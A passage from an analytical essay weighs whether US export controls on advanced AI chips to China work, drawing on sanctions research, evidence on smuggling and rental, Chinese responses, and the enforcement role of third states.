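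Robert Pape had criticized an earlier edition, which found 40 successes in 115 cases, in his 1997 article *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*. He accepted five of those successes, or about 4% of all the cases. He counted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the sender's demands after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and if no other explanation was more credible. Of the 35 cases he rejected, he thought that force had settled 18, the target had never conceded in eight, six were commercial disputes, and three were unclear. Elliott replied that sanctions usually work alongside other kinds of pressure, so discarding cases in which force also played a part understates the contribution of sanctions.

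Neither success rate shows how likely the chip controls are to work. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in 51% of cases when the sender wanted a modest policy change, but in 31% when it wanted to weaken the target's military power, which is closer to BIS's goal. Pape excluded attempts to weaken an enemy's economy for military reasons, because he was studying whether sanctions change a government's mind. By his definition, the chip controls could deprive China of most of the compute it wants and still not count as successful sanctions.

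Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015), which bears more directly on third states, covers more than sixty years of American sanctions. Like Hufbauer, Early counted sanctions as successful if the target gave way at least partly and the sanctions helped bring that about. He found that sanctions were much less likely to succeed when a third state greatly expanded its trade with the target or gave it large amounts of aid. The states that did so for profit were often close American allies, whose companies traded easily with both sides and whose governments did not expect severe punishment.

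This pattern fits the chip trade fairly well. Alleged diversion routes run through Singapore, a close US security partner, and Thailand, a US treaty ally. But Early mostly studied trade that third-state governments openly allowed. Renting chips to Chinese companies resembles that trade, while smuggling through a false customer is partly hidden from those governments.

### The case that the controls work

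Supporters of the controls can point to Chinese buyers' continued demand for foreign chips. Among the 22 notable Chinese models for which CNAS had hardware information, only two had been trained on Chinese chips by 2025. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Buyers would not pay smugglers large premiums, or send engineers to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, if they could get equally good chips at home.

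McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. He wrote it for the Council on Foreign Relations after the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow H200 sales. TrendForce's *U.S. Council* reports that the council projects the gap between the two companies' chips could reach 17 times by late 2027. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also thinks the controls should stay. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) quotes him as saying that if Nvidia sold its chips freely to China, China would probably overtake the United States.

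This case compares today's China with one that could buy Nvidia's newest chips without limit. Such a China would plausibly have much more compute. It is less certain that its models would be better than America's, since American companies would still have more money and Nvidia's limited supply would still go to whoever paid most. Mast and his colleague said after a classified briefing that the controls had strengthened America's advantage, but they published no evidence that would let others check this claim.

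### The case that they fail or backfire

Critics can reply that the controls have not kept chips out of China or kept Chinese models far behind. If smuggled chips make up a third of the compute in China and Chinese developers rent another million H100-equivalents abroad, those developers get more foreign compute by going around the controls than they ever bought legally. The Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests they were not very scarce there, although weak demand could also explain the lower prices.

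The more serious criticism is that the controls create Nvidia's future competitors. In 2024, about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its 910Bs, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that after Washington restricted the H20, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that "shielding Chinese chip makers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad", according to The Korea Times. On this view, American sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

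IFP answers that Chinese chipmakers already have more customers than they can supply, because controls on chipmaking machines keep them from producing at scale. Losing some of those customers to Nvidia would not slow them much. Beijing can also guarantee them a market by keeping American chips out of important infrastructure. This reply is strong while manufacturing limits how many chips they can sell, but it will weaken if Chinese factories expand, since customers who have spent years adapting their software to Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia.

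Whether the controls backfired depends on how fast China's chip industry would have grown if Nvidia had kept selling freely. Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before 2022, so not all of the growth since then is a response to American rules. Huawei's production figures also overstate its independence. The 910C relied heavily on foreign processors and memory, so part of the growth in 2025 reflects weak enforcement of the controls rather than self-reliance.

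The United States' lead over China in AI chips may not last, even if China's current chips are weak. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites Gerard DiPippo of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, who warns Western governments not to be surprised if China catches up or makes breakthroughs. The controls could succeed for several years and still leave the United States facing a stronger independent supplier. Whether that trade-off is a good one depends on how much the United States expects to gain from being ahead in the meantime.

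### How Beijing sees it

Chinese officials dispute that the controls work. They call the controls an attempt to hold back China's development, and say such pressure only strengthens the country's determination to rely on itself. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily in June 2025 that there was no need to worry about chips. He admitted that Huawei's chips were a generation behind America's, but said the company could make up for this by connecting many of them and using better mathematics.

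China's conduct partly supports this view. China restricted imports of the H20 after the United States had allowed sales to resume, which a government desperate for compute would be unlikely to do. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese negotiators also wanted the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory. A government can sensibly refuse finished chips that compete with its own industry while asking for the parts that industry lacks. On that reading, the memory controls hurt China more than the H20 restriction did.

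China's import restrictions also make it harder to measure what American controls have achieved. If Chinese officials discourage companies from buying H200s, low deliveries are partly a result of China's own industrial policy. It would then be a mistake to attribute the low deliveries entirely to American controls, or to count all the lost sales as a cost of those controls.

### How much credit third states deserve

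The United States needed little foreign help to stop Nvidia's own sales, because Nvidia is an American company with a great deal to lose by disobeying. Chinese companies had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the licence requirement of April 2025 stopped the legal trade.

Third states matter most to the controls on chipmaking. The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China. Because only one company makes these machines and only one government licenses their export, the control is almost the same thing as its enforcement abroad. Controls on components have worked less well, since Huawei's chips have contained TSMC processors and South Korean memory. CNAS notes that the United States investigated TSMC over its role. The Dutch refusal probably limits Huawei more today than anything a trading hub has done.

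There is much less evidence that enforcement in trading hubs has reduced smuggling. Two of the best-documented interceptions kept about 1,200 chips from reaching China, equal to about 0.25% of the 466,000 that Epoch estimates smugglers delivered by the end of 2025. BIS detained 728 of them, all H200s, in New Jersey rather than in a trading hub. The rest, 448 B300s if each server holds eight, are still in Taiwan. Arrests and inspections may have deterred other shipments, but nobody has measured how many.

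The timing also does not suggest that third states' measures reduced smuggling. Singapore filed its first server fraud charges in February 2025 and Malaysia introduced its permit rule that July, yet Epoch estimates that smuggled compute tripled that year. Smuggling might have grown faster without these measures, because the H20 restriction and the arrival of the B200 both made it more attractive. Researchers could test this by comparing China's monthly server imports from Malaysia before and after July 2025 with its imports from neighbours without such a rule. Epoch's published totals combine 2024 and 2025, so they cannot show whether the trade fell after the rule began.

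Third states could still achieve a lot. Smuggled and rented chips make up about 55% of the compute that Chinese developers can use, if Epoch's figure for smuggling and ChinaTalk's figures for the other sources are right. Most of these chips pass through or stay in third states. BIS's February 2027 deadline for existing rentals will be an early test. If Chinese customers leave Johor, researchers will have to find out whether those customers lost the compute or rented it elsewhere.
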